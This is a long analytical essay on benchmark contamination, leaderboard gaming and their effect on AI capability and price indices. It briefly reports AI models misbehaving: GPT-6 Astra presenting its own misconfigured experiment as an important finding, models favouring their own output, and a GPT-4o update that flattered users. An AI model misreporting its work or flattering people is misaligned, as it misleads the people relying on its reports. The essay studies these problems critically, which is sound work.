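They have none in either capability index. An editor at Artificial Analysis decides that coding is worth as much as science, and that FrontierCode is worth three times as much as GDP.pdf. The company's indices for single professions come closer to what users need. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each ability by how often it comes up in the profession's work, so the finance index gives 30% to multi-step office tasks and 25% to business knowledge. But how often a task comes up is a poor guide to its value, since an accountant may answer one question a year that is worth more to the client than a month of bookkeeping.

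Epoch's index weights benchmarks mostly by the pattern of scores. A benchmark has more influence if its slope is steep, meaning that scores on it rise quickly with the ability implied by the other benchmarks. A test of a skill that customers value but that has little to do with the other skills tested, such as a good manner with upset callers, would get a shallow slope and hardly affect the result. Epoch warns that a specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its field.

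This index also depends on editorial decisions, because Epoch's staff choose the benchmarks and prepare the scores. They adjust for lucky guesses, for example, so 70% on a test with four options per question becomes 60%. They also correct for faulty questions. After Epoch found errors in 43% of the problems in the main part of an early version of FrontierMath, it rescaled the scores so that a model earns full marks for getting the other 57% right.

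Leaving prices out also removes a safeguard. When buyers notice tailoring, the prices they pay can eventually correct a hedonic index. If customers found that a high-scoring AI model worked badly and all left for a rival, its price might collapse, but neither capability index would change until someone added a benchmark that caught the fault.

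## Do AI developers improve their scores more than their models?

Suppose a customer is choosing between model A, which scores 80% on a published benchmark, and model B, which scores 75%. A tester then writes new questions of the same kind. If both models score 10 points lower on them, both published scores were too high, but A is still the better choice. If A drops to 65% and B stays at 75%, the published ranking was wrong. Even if both models repeat their old scores, A's developer may have neglected something the benchmark doesn't test, such as whether the model admits when it doesn't know an answer.

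People often treat evidence of inflated scores as evidence of wrong rankings or neglected qualities. Inflated scores are by far the easiest of the three to demonstrate, because a tester needs only new questions.

### Exam questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. A developer who puts them there on purpose is cheating. But contamination can also be accidental, because developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, which often includes benchmarks.

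In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, looked for signs of contamination in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI had published in 2021. They had people write a new set of roughly 1,200 problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. They matched the new problems to the old ones in the number of steps and the share of people who could solve them, and kept the new set private.

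The first version of their paper reported drops of up to 13 points on the new problems, and a revised version reported a largest drop of 8. Models of almost every size in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new set, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about equally well on both. If the new problems had simply been harder, the leading models should have done worse on them too, although the difference would be harder to see in a model that gets nearly everything right.

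A language model assigns a high probability to text it has memorised, so the team also measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K problems. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorisation therefore explains part of the pattern, but most of the variation must have other causes. For example, developers may have trained on imitations of GSM8K or released whichever version of a model did best on it. The models with inflated scores could still do maths. One of Microsoft's Phi-3 models scored almost 10 points lower on the new problems but still solved over 68% of them.

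### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

GSM8K is too easy to separate today's models, and the debate now centers on coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the project's code and writes a fix, which must pass tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in 2024, and for the next year and a half developers routinely quoted their models' scores on them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to stop too.

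OpenAI gave two reasons, which affect scores in opposite directions. The first was that many tests reject correct fixes. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to bugs it didn't describe. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%.

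The second reason was contamination, which can help a model pass even a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that wasn't specified in the bug report, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best published score rose in the previous six months.

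OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some bug reports or fixes. Given only a task's reference number, Gemini recited details of the bug report and the fix, including the exact line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't given too much away. The exercise showed that all three models had seen some of the material, but it didn't measure what share of the tasks they had memorised or how many points this added to their scores.

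OpenAI had a possible motive for abandoning the benchmark, because a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had the best score. But some of the most damaging evidence came from OpenAI's own model, and Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The contamination needn't involve cheating, because the fixes are public code, and developers train on public code to make their models better at programming.

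An index reduces the effect of this kind of error. In the previous section's example, with ten equally weighted benchmarks, raising one score from 74.9% to 80.9% would add 0.6 points to a plain average and 0.035 to estimated ability. If contamination raised every model's logit on one benchmark by the same amount, Epoch's formula would lower that benchmark's estimated difficulty and leave the estimated abilities unchanged. Unequal contamination is more harmful. A benchmark's answers have had more time to spread online before newer models are trained, so some of the apparent progress may come from training on those answers.

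### Do scores fall on private or unfamiliar tests?

OpenAI recommended another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. When it repeated the questioning, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could recite a complete fix. Scale AI, which built SWE-bench Pro, also keeps a private set of 276 tasks from the commercial code of start-up companies. Its results from 2025 allow a direct comparison:

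| Model | Public tasks | Private commercial tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |

Both scores fell, and the order of the two models changed. But the private tasks come from different companies' code and may be harder. With 276 tasks, chance alone can move each private score by about 4 points either way, which may explain the change of order.

The hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath gave the opposite result. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has the problems and solutions for 28 of its 48 hardest problems, while Epoch kept the other 20 private. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had (18%) and 10 of the 20 that it didn't (50%). The private problems may have been easier, but contamination would produce a higher score on the problems OpenAI had.

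Later in 2026, Epoch's researchers compared language models' results on Slay the Spire, a strategy game that came out nearly a decade ago, and its 2026 sequel, Slay the Spire 2. Models have read much more about the original. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate alone doesn't show whether having read more about a game helps a model play it.

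Human results help correct for the difference in difficulty. The best human players win an estimated 85% of runs at the original's hardest setting and about 95% at the sequel's. If Astra's log-odds of winning had risen by as much as theirs, it would have won about 41% of runs in the sequel. It fell 6 points short of that, which could reflect its greater knowledge of the old game or noise in the estimates. Either way, most of its skill carried over to a game it knew less about.

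### Choosing which model to enter

A developer can also raise its score without contamination by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, has no fixed questions to leak, but developers could test unreleased models privately and withdraw the ones that did badly.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined about two million of these contests. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the months before releasing Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same leaderboard.

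Suppose a developer enters 27 identical variants in 3,000 contests each. Chance alone gives each rating a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about two standard errors too high, so the developer gains roughly 13 points by publishing only that result. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Singh and colleagues saw a similar amount of noise when they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model and got ratings 17 points apart.

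LM Arena replied that any developer could test models privately and that its leaderboard listed only publicly available models. It also kept collecting votes on those models, which gradually removes the advantage of a lucky start. It objected that the paper's simulation treated variants as equally good when some are better than others. A developer who releases the variant that voters liked best may be releasing a better product. That is a fair point, but it assumes that customers get the same model that is on the leaderboard.

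In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had a rating of 1,417, which put it second on LM Arena's leaderboard. Meta noted in the announcement that the rating belonged to an experimental chat version. That version gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The version that people could download behaved quite differently, and it came 32nd when LM Arena tested it.

LM Arena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the company had customised the experimental version to please voters. Meta denied training on benchmark questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This is the clearest case of a wrong ranking, since anyone who downloaded Maverick because it ranked second got a model that voters ranked thirty places lower.

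### Practising for the kind of test

Most benchmark preparation breaks no rules. A developer who knows that customers will look at maths scores can train a model on thousands of maths problems that aren't in the test, much as a school sets practice papers. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt tried to measure how much this matters. They distinguished it from contamination and didn't consider it malpractice.

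They studied more than 50 openly available models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. Their basic equation was:

score = effect of computing power + newer-model effect

This resembles the time-dummy regression for laptops, with the computing power used in training in place of memory size and the newer-model effect in place of the period effect. Models released after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, and well over 10 points higher on GSM8K, than older models trained with the same computing power. Developers appeared to have found much better ways of turning computing power into ability.

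The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on multiple-choice questions before MMLU and on maths problems before GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, which eliminated the newer models' advantage. The most likely explanation is that the newer models had already had similar training. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models had also looked more efficient than Meta's Llama 2 models, but after the extra training the two families performed similarly for the computing power used to train them.

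The newer models' scores are still accurate. A customer who wants a model to solve school maths problems benefits if the developer has already trained it to do so, and the older models would do worse until somebody trained them too. But the 7 points on MMLU don't show that the newer models are better at everything else. The study covers older, fairly small models on two benchmarks that developers no longer use to compare their best systems, so the size of the effect may be different now.

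*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment on the same kind of practice. Singh and colleagues trained copies of one model on data with different proportions of LM Arena conversations. As the proportion rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test meant to predict LM Arena results, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, which the training wasn't aimed at, didn't improve. LM Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and that an AI model judges the answers, so the gain in votes from real people might be smaller.

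### When rankings survive

Older evidence from image recognition is more reassuring. For years, researchers had tuned their programs on the same two sets of test images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and many suspected the programs had adapted to those particular images. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

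But the ranking of the programs hardly changed. On ImageNet, each extra point on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, so the progress was real. If researchers had mainly been fitting their programs to the old images, the most heavily tuned programs should have lost the most. A later study by Logan Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of the ImageNet drop to a bias in how the replication chose its images, which made the new set harder. They estimated that correcting for this bias shrinks the drop from almost 12 points to less than 4. Fitting to the old images was therefore mostly the wrong explanation for the lower scores, which is a good reason for caution in interpreting other gaps between old and new tests.

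The precedent applies less well to language models. The image programs learned from a training set that came with the benchmark and was unlikely to include the test answers, whereas a language model's training data may include answers published on the internet. Academic researchers in 2019 also had less money at stake in a benchmark than AI companies have today.

The strong correlation among benchmarks also suggests that higher scores reflect more capable models. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found in 2024 that a single underlying factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores across a range of standard benchmarks. If developers had merely prepared for each test separately, a model's score on one would be a poor guide to its scores on the others. Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt strengthened this evidence with the train-before-test method. When they gave 61 models equal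 practice for each of 24 benchmarks, the benchmarks' rankings became much more similar, because unequal preparation had been hiding some of the agreement.

The correlation is less useful to a customer choosing between the best few models. It is high partly because researchers calculate it across models that range from very weak to very strong. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9 across all models. Among leading models whose scores on the first benchmark vary only a fifth as much, the correlation would be about 0.38. A 2026 model will still beat a 2023 one on both benchmarks, but the best 2026 model on one may not be the best on the other. A correlation among published benchmarks also can't show how well models do on something that none of those benchmarks tests.

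### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI publishes a capability index and can check whether the index predicts useful work by trying AI models on its own staff's jobs. In a first round in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research project design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got about the same background information as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

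In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff marked AI models' work by the standards they would apply to a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each, meaning their work met 65% of the items on the marking scheme. According to the paper, a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

The second round, in November, tested their successors. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Two of the six, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks and Astra 65%. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.2's index value as 174.

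| Model | Round | Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch's own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | About the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |

GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than its predecessor on Epoch's tasks, although its index value was about five points higher. Claude gained eight points on the index and 17 on the tasks. At face value, these results mean that the index overstated the progress between the two Astra models and did not show a large difference between the two companies' best models.

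The sample is too small for these numbers to be reliable, though. If there were again 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models typically varied by 25 points from one task to another, the 95% margin of error on the average gap would be about plus or minus 17 points, so a 17-point lead would be of borderline statistical significance. The two rounds may also not be strictly comparable, because Epoch changes the tasks as models improve. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try.

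The index is also uncertain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164, two or three points lower than the October figures for the same models. Epoch recalculates the index as new scores come in, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

The choice of tasks also affects which models score well. Epoch chose work that its own staff do, which favours models that are good at charts, reports and planning research. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a work benchmark called GDPx, with 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance, law and cybersecurity. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, although they rate it poorly at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the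 best models to have the most impact, and left out others such as government and real estate. A bank might therefore learn more from GDPx, and a small research institute might learn more from Epoch's results.

Even a reliable 17-point gap wouldn't prove that OpenAI had tailored Astra to the benchmarks. Lee's figures suggest that the gap could instead reflect uneven abilities. On maths benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra had an index value of 170, a record at the time, but on software engineering it had 164, below Fable 5.1's 167. If that pattern continued in GPT-6.2 Astra, its strength in maths would raise its overall index value but do little to help it with a graphic design task. The published benchmarks would then have measured each ability correctly, but combining the results into a single number would have obscured the difference.

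The mistakes in the October round are more informative than the averages. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. In the November round, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which gives reason to doubt benchmarks graded by AI models.

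Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how much useful work a model can do. Only one is tailoring, where developers sometimes train for particular benchmarks. Benchmark designers also favour tasks that are easy to mark, and they often set the difficulty to distinguish new AI models from old ones rather than to compare models with people. Even a developer that did no tailoring would therefore have a gap between its scores and its customers' experience.

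Many people suspect that developers of open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, tailor more heavily, because their models often score close to the best closed ones on published benchmarks. Some evidence supports this. Phi and Mistral, the families with clear gaps on GSM1k, were mostly open-weight, and in Epoch's October round the open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks such as coding, where the best closed models did well. But open-weight models trail on published tests too. In cybersecurity, Epoch put the best of them six to seven months behind the closed ones. To show that they fall further behind on unpublished tests, a researcher would have to measure the lag in months on both kinds of test, in the same field and for the same models. Otherwise, a low score on Epoch's tasks could just reflect a weaker model.

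### Qualities that no benchmark tests

Neglect is harder to prove than inflated scores or a wrong ranking, because somebody has to measure a quality that the benchmarks leave out. The evaluation group METR did this for code. It asked maintainers of three SWE-bench projects, who decide which changes to accept, to review AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The models dated from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes, even after METR adjusted for the original human fixes they would also have rejected. Common reasons included poor code quality, which the tests don't check.

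This shows that a passing score covers only part of what a software project needs. It isn't yet evidence that developers neglect code quality, since the quality of the models' code may have been improving as fast as their test scores. As with European cars, a growing gap between the two would be better evidence than a large one. Researchers also have no comparison group like the one Lu had for nursing homes, because AI developers all face the same public benchmarks at the same time.

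OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, comes closer to showing the mechanism. OpenAI trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the company went ahead. The new version praised bad ideas and agreed with users who were plainly wrong. OpenAI withdrew it within days, because flattery is easy for millions of users to notice. A subtler loss, such as slightly worse advice on a rare illness, might have gone unfixed for much longer.

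## What happens when benchmark scores are used to adjust prices?

A hedonic regression for laptops uses memory size as a measured characteristic, and economists have started to try using benchmark scores the same way for AI models. If developers have tailored their models to the benchmarks, the resulting price index will count the tailoring as better quality and understate inflation.

Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) used benchmark scores to investigate a strange jump in American software prices. The Federal Reserve published their note, *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, in May.

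### The jump in software prices

Between November 2025 and March 2026, the official price index for computer software and accessories rose by about 20%, an annual rate of 73.1%. It had fallen by about 5% a year since 2000. The category makes up only 1.2% of the core personal consumption expenditures index, which leaves out food and energy and is one of the Federal Reserve's main guides to inflation. But the jump added 0.66 percentage points to core inflation, which ran at an annual rate of 4.38% over those four months.

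Part of the problem may be that two agencies' software categories cover different products. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles this index, took its software prices from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index. That index's software category includes flash drives and blank discs, while BEA's contains no physical accessories. Barbarino and colleagues found that the prices of best-selling flash drives had risen 69% since November, largely because AI data centres need the same kind of memory chip.

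The agencies also give software very different weights. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks households what they spend, and software makes up only 0.035% of its core index, so the same jump added only about 0.02 points to the core consumer price index. BEA starts from what businesses say they sold to consumers and arrives at a weight of 1.2%. Manuel Abecasis of Goldman Sachs has suggested that this may be too high, because businesses may be counting software that people buy mainly for work.

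The other possible explanation is a change in quality. The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes no explicit quality adjustment for software and relies on matched models. That worked reasonably well for boxed software, because the old version got cheaper when a new one came out and the index captured the discount. A subscription has no old version to discount, so if a publisher adds an AI assistant and raises the monthly fee from 10 to 12 dollars, the index may show a 20% price rise even if the assistant is worth the extra 2 dollars. Part of a higher fee may also cover heavier use, since the publisher has to pay for the computing time each question to the assistant takes.

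### From benchmark gains to core inflation

Barbarino and colleagues first removed accessories, which they estimated made up 30% of the consumer price category and had risen in price at an annual rate of 70.6%. Accessories therefore accounted for about 21.1 of the 73.1 points, leaving 52.0. Software has the other 70% of the weight, so its price must have risen at an annual rate of 52.0 / 0.70 = 74.3%.

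They then estimated how much better software had become. They compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro, on benchmarks in fields such as coding, maths, law, finance and medicine. Across 117 comparisons, the newer model scored 39.4% higher on average. The gain was 56.5% for GPT, 38.3% for Claude and 25.3% for Gemini.

Barbarino and colleagues assumed that only a quarter of the average gain reached the software that consumers buy. On that assumption software got 9.85% better in four months, or 32.6% better at an annual rate. Dividing the price change by the quality change gives:

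1.743 / 1.326 = 1.3145

The quality-adjusted price of software therefore rose at 31.45% a year. Multiplied by software's 70% weight, that is 22.0% for the category. Their results, all at annual rates, were:

| | Software and accessories | Core inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 73.1% | 4.38% |
| Accessories removed | 52.0% | 4.22% |
| Accessories removed, a quarter of benchmark gains counted as quality | 22.0% | 3.96% |
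| Accessories removed, half of benchmark gains counted as quality | 1.1% | 3.73% |
| Software prices assumed to follow their long-run trend | −5.3% | 3.65% |

The basket correction looks wrong. Removing accessories should leave only software in the index, and by these estimates software prices rose at a rate of 74.3%, slightly faster than the whole category. Barbarino and colleagues got 52.0% because they subtracted the accessories but kept software's weight at 70%, as if the other 30% of the basket had not changed in price. If software gets the full weight, the quality-adjusted rise is 31.45% instead of 22.0%, and core inflation is about 4.05% instead of 3.96%.

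The 74.3% is also an inference. Nobody outside the Bureau of Labor Statistics can see the weight of accessories in the index, so Barbarino and colleagues estimated it from how the index had moved with producer prices since 2024. Their statistical model explained only 35% of the variation. Household spending data suggest that portable memory has a weight of about 11%, not 30%.

The quality adjustment depends even more on judgement. Barbarino and colleagues warn that benchmark gains "likely reflect an upper bound" on the improvement in consumer software, so they counted only a quarter of the gain, but they had no data on the right share. Counting half would almost cancel the rise in software prices, and counting all of it would turn the rise into a fall of 36% a year. The category also includes phone apps and video games, and GPT-5.4's improvement over GPT-5.1 in law doesn't make games better.

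The note's method can be used to estimate how tailoring would affect the inflation figure. If a quarter of the 39.4% gain came from developers preparing for the tests and brought customers no benefit, correcting for this would raise core inflation from 3.96% to about 4.02% under the note's other assumptions. The error is small, but it comes from a category with a weight of only 1.2%, and it would grow if statisticians adjusted more products this way.

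### Why a percentage gain is a poor unit

A model that improves from 20% to 40% on a benchmark has raised its score by 100%. One that improves from 80% to 90% has raised its score by only 12.5%, although it now makes half as many mistakes. On the logit scale that Epoch AI uses for its capability index, the two improvements are nearly the same size.

| Change in score | Percentage gain | Reduction in mistakes | Change in logit |
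|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 100% | 25% | 0.98 |
| 80% to 90% | 12.5% | 50% | 0.81 |

The percentage gain also depends on how many easy questions the benchmark's designer included. Suppose a benchmark has 100 hard questions, and the old model answers 20 correctly while the new one answers 40. If the designer adds 100 easy questions that both models get right, the scores become 60% and 70%, and the gain shrinks from 100% to 17%, even though the new model's advantage on the hard questions is unchanged.

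Averaging percentage gains gives most of the influence to benchmarks on which the older model did badly. If nine benchmark scores each rise by 10% and a tenth rises from 2% to 6%, the average gain is 29%. Designers want new benchmarks to be hard for current models, so scores on them tend to start very low. The average therefore depends heavily on how many new benchmarks the statistician includes.

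The logit scale avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't measure what an improvement is worth in money. Dividing a price by 1.326 assumes that software with a 32.6% higher quality score is worth 32.6% more to the buyer. A hedonic regression instead estimates this value from market prices. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel used benchmark scores in such a regression for microprocessors in 2018, and found that the official matched-model index had understated how fast prices were falling.

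### A hedonic index for AI models

Zhu applied the same idea to AI models in *The Price of Intelligence*, using the prices that companies post for access to models through their own software. Prices are per million tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Zhu recovered most of the price history from archived web pages. The November 2026 version of the paper has 21,024 prices for 3,208 models, from February 2024 to August 2026.

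Zhu's regression is the time-dummy equation from the laptop example, but it replaces memory size with a model's capability, estimated from its benchmark scores. Only 500 models had both a price and a capability estimate. Because the value of capability changes over time, Zhu refitted the regression for each overlapping 13-month period and joined the results.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40%. A matched-model index of the same market, which compares each product only with itself, fell by 0.07, or 7%. As with the computers that Pakes studied, this method misses most of the change, because a new AI model usually launches at a price close to that of the models it outperforms, and those older models seldom get much cheaper.

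The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logs. Rising capability contributed a fall of 0.58, which gives the net fall of 0.51 in the quality-adjusted price. The whole decline therefore comes from the capability estimates, so the index can be no more reliable than those estimates.

The size of the decline is uncertain even if the capability scale is sound. The 95% interval runs from 10% to 59% a year. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. Zhu used list prices because discounts for large customers are mostly secret. He also had no sales figures for weighting the models over the whole period.

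A job can cost more even when the price per token falls. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens to solve the same problem, the customer pays 50% more. Zhu multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model needs for a fixed set of tests. Of the three resulting indices, two rose and one fell, and all three had intervals that included zero. The token counts came from one set of measurements in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months, so these data can't show whether completed work became cheaper.

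### Why the distances between models matter

A customer can choose the best model from a ranking alone, but calculating a quality-adjusted price index also requires measuring how much the models differ in quality.

Suppose that last year model A had an ability of 0 and cost 1 dollar, while model B had an ability of 1 and cost 2 dollars. One extra unit of ability doubled the price. This year model C arrives at 2 dollars. If C has an ability of 2, last year's pattern implies that it would have cost 4 dollars last year, so the quality-adjusted price has halved. If C has an ability of 1.2, it is still the best model, but it would have cost 2.30 dollars last year, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by only 13%.

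Doubling the ability scores of A, B and C would not change the result, because each unit of ability would then be worth less. The result depends on how large C's lead over B is relative to B's lead over A. If a benchmark exaggerates C's lead, prices will appear to fall faster than they really do, even if the benchmark ranks all three correctly.

### What happened without six suspect benchmarks

Zhu's scale uses ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones, and developers supplied about twice as large a share of the scores on those ten as on the others. Zhu tested the ten for signs of contamination by comparing models with the same estimated capability but different release years, to see whether a benchmark was easier for one group than for the other. If a benchmark's answers had spread online, for example, later models should do better on it than their other scores predict. Nine benchmarks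 had enough data, and six of them failed the test: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and three older tests of common sense or school science.

Zhu then re-estimated capability without the six. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. The estimated fall in prices slowed by an amount that depended on how Zhu handled uncertainty about capability.

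That uncertainty is large for some models, because capability is much harder to estimate from three benchmark scores than from thirty. Zhu tried three treatments. The first, which Zhu had committed to in advance, draws 20 possible capabilities for each model from the range that its scores allow, and combines the results. These random draws don't use price data, so they weaken the measured link between capability and price and make the estimated decline too slow. The second treatment, regression calibration, pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that first appeared in the same month. The third treats every estimate as exact.

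| Treatment of uncertainty | Annual fall in logs, all ten benchmarks | Without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws, chosen in advance | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Estimates at face value | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

If the estimates are taken at face value, removing the six benchmarks slows the hedonic index's annual fall from 59% to 32%. Under the treatment Zhu chose in advance, the interval for this slowdown includes zero, so it may be due to chance. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is right. Without the six benchmarks, the hedonic index still falls about five times as fast as the matched-model index, but only the face-value version has an interval that excludes zero.

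The slowdown came from a lower estimated price for capability. With all ten benchmarks, and taking the estimates at face value, a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost about 2.7 times as much. Without the six, it cost only about 1.6 times as much. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations in both cases, so the quality adjustment was about half as large without the six.

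Checking the capability scale against other rankings wouldn't have revealed this. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's index and 0.70 with LM Arena's votes, but rank correlation doesn't measure how far apart the models are. Zhu says that almost any competent measure would pass such checks. A stricter comparison used the answers to individual questions on five benchmarks. The typical rank correlation was 0.73, but for chess puzzles it was 0.10.

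### Were the six benchmarks contaminated?

The test results don't prove that answers leaked, because models from different years also differ in other ways. Developers changed how they trained models, and newer models reason at length before answering, which helps more with maths problems than with questions about everyday situations. Two of the six benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, are also ones on which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced newer models' advantage to practice on similar tasks. Such practice would make a benchmark fail Zhu's test even if no questions had leaked. A benchmark could also fail because later models did worse than expected, since the test responds to differences in either direction.

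Zhu had planned a more direct test, comparing models released before a benchmark was published with those released after. Zhu couldn't use it on seven of the ten benchmarks because almost every model in the data came out after they were published. The other three, WeirdML, METR's time horizons and a set of mock maths olympiad questions, all failed it. Zhu's second scale still includes these three because Zhu used the other test to choose which benchmarks to remove, so it isn't necessarily cleaner than the first.

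The change in the index doesn't look like simple contamination either. If the six benchmarks had inflated newer models' scores, removing them should have reduced the estimated gain in capability. Instead, the gain rose slightly, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations, although measuring in standard deviations could hide some of a reduction. Zhu did show that the measured price decline can depend heavily on a few old benchmarks, whatever is wrong with them.

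### Other estimates of AI prices

Published estimates of how fast AI prices are falling differ enormously, mainly because researchers hold different things constant. Zhu compares several. The OECD adjusted prices for model characteristics, and included models for images and other media. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates the price of reaching a given benchmark score. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated the cost of reaching a given level of performance, allowing for the number of tokens a model uses.

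| Estimate | What it holds constant | Annual fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models, 2025–26 | The individual model | 7% |
| Zhu, hedonic index, 2025–26 | Capability | 40% (29 to 59% across versions) |
| OECD, March 2023 to January 2025 | Model characteristics | About 58% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score | 80 to 90% |
| Emberson and Roodman, since 2023 | Performance, at the lowest cost per task | About 92% |

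The last two estimates track the lowest price of reaching a fixed standard, while a price index averages over the whole market, so they can differ and both be right. If one company launches a very cheap model that matches last year's best score, the price of that score falls sharply, but customers who stay with other models pay the same as before. The choice of standard also matters a great deal. An earlier Epoch study found that prices had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark score.

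An estimate that follows the cheapest model is also especially exposed to tailoring. Suppose 50 small models are on sale and one has been heavily trained on questions like those in the benchmark. It may be the only cheap model to reach the required score, and so its price would determine the estimate. In Zhu's hedonic index, the same model would be one of hundreds of models.

### Could official statistics use benchmark scores?

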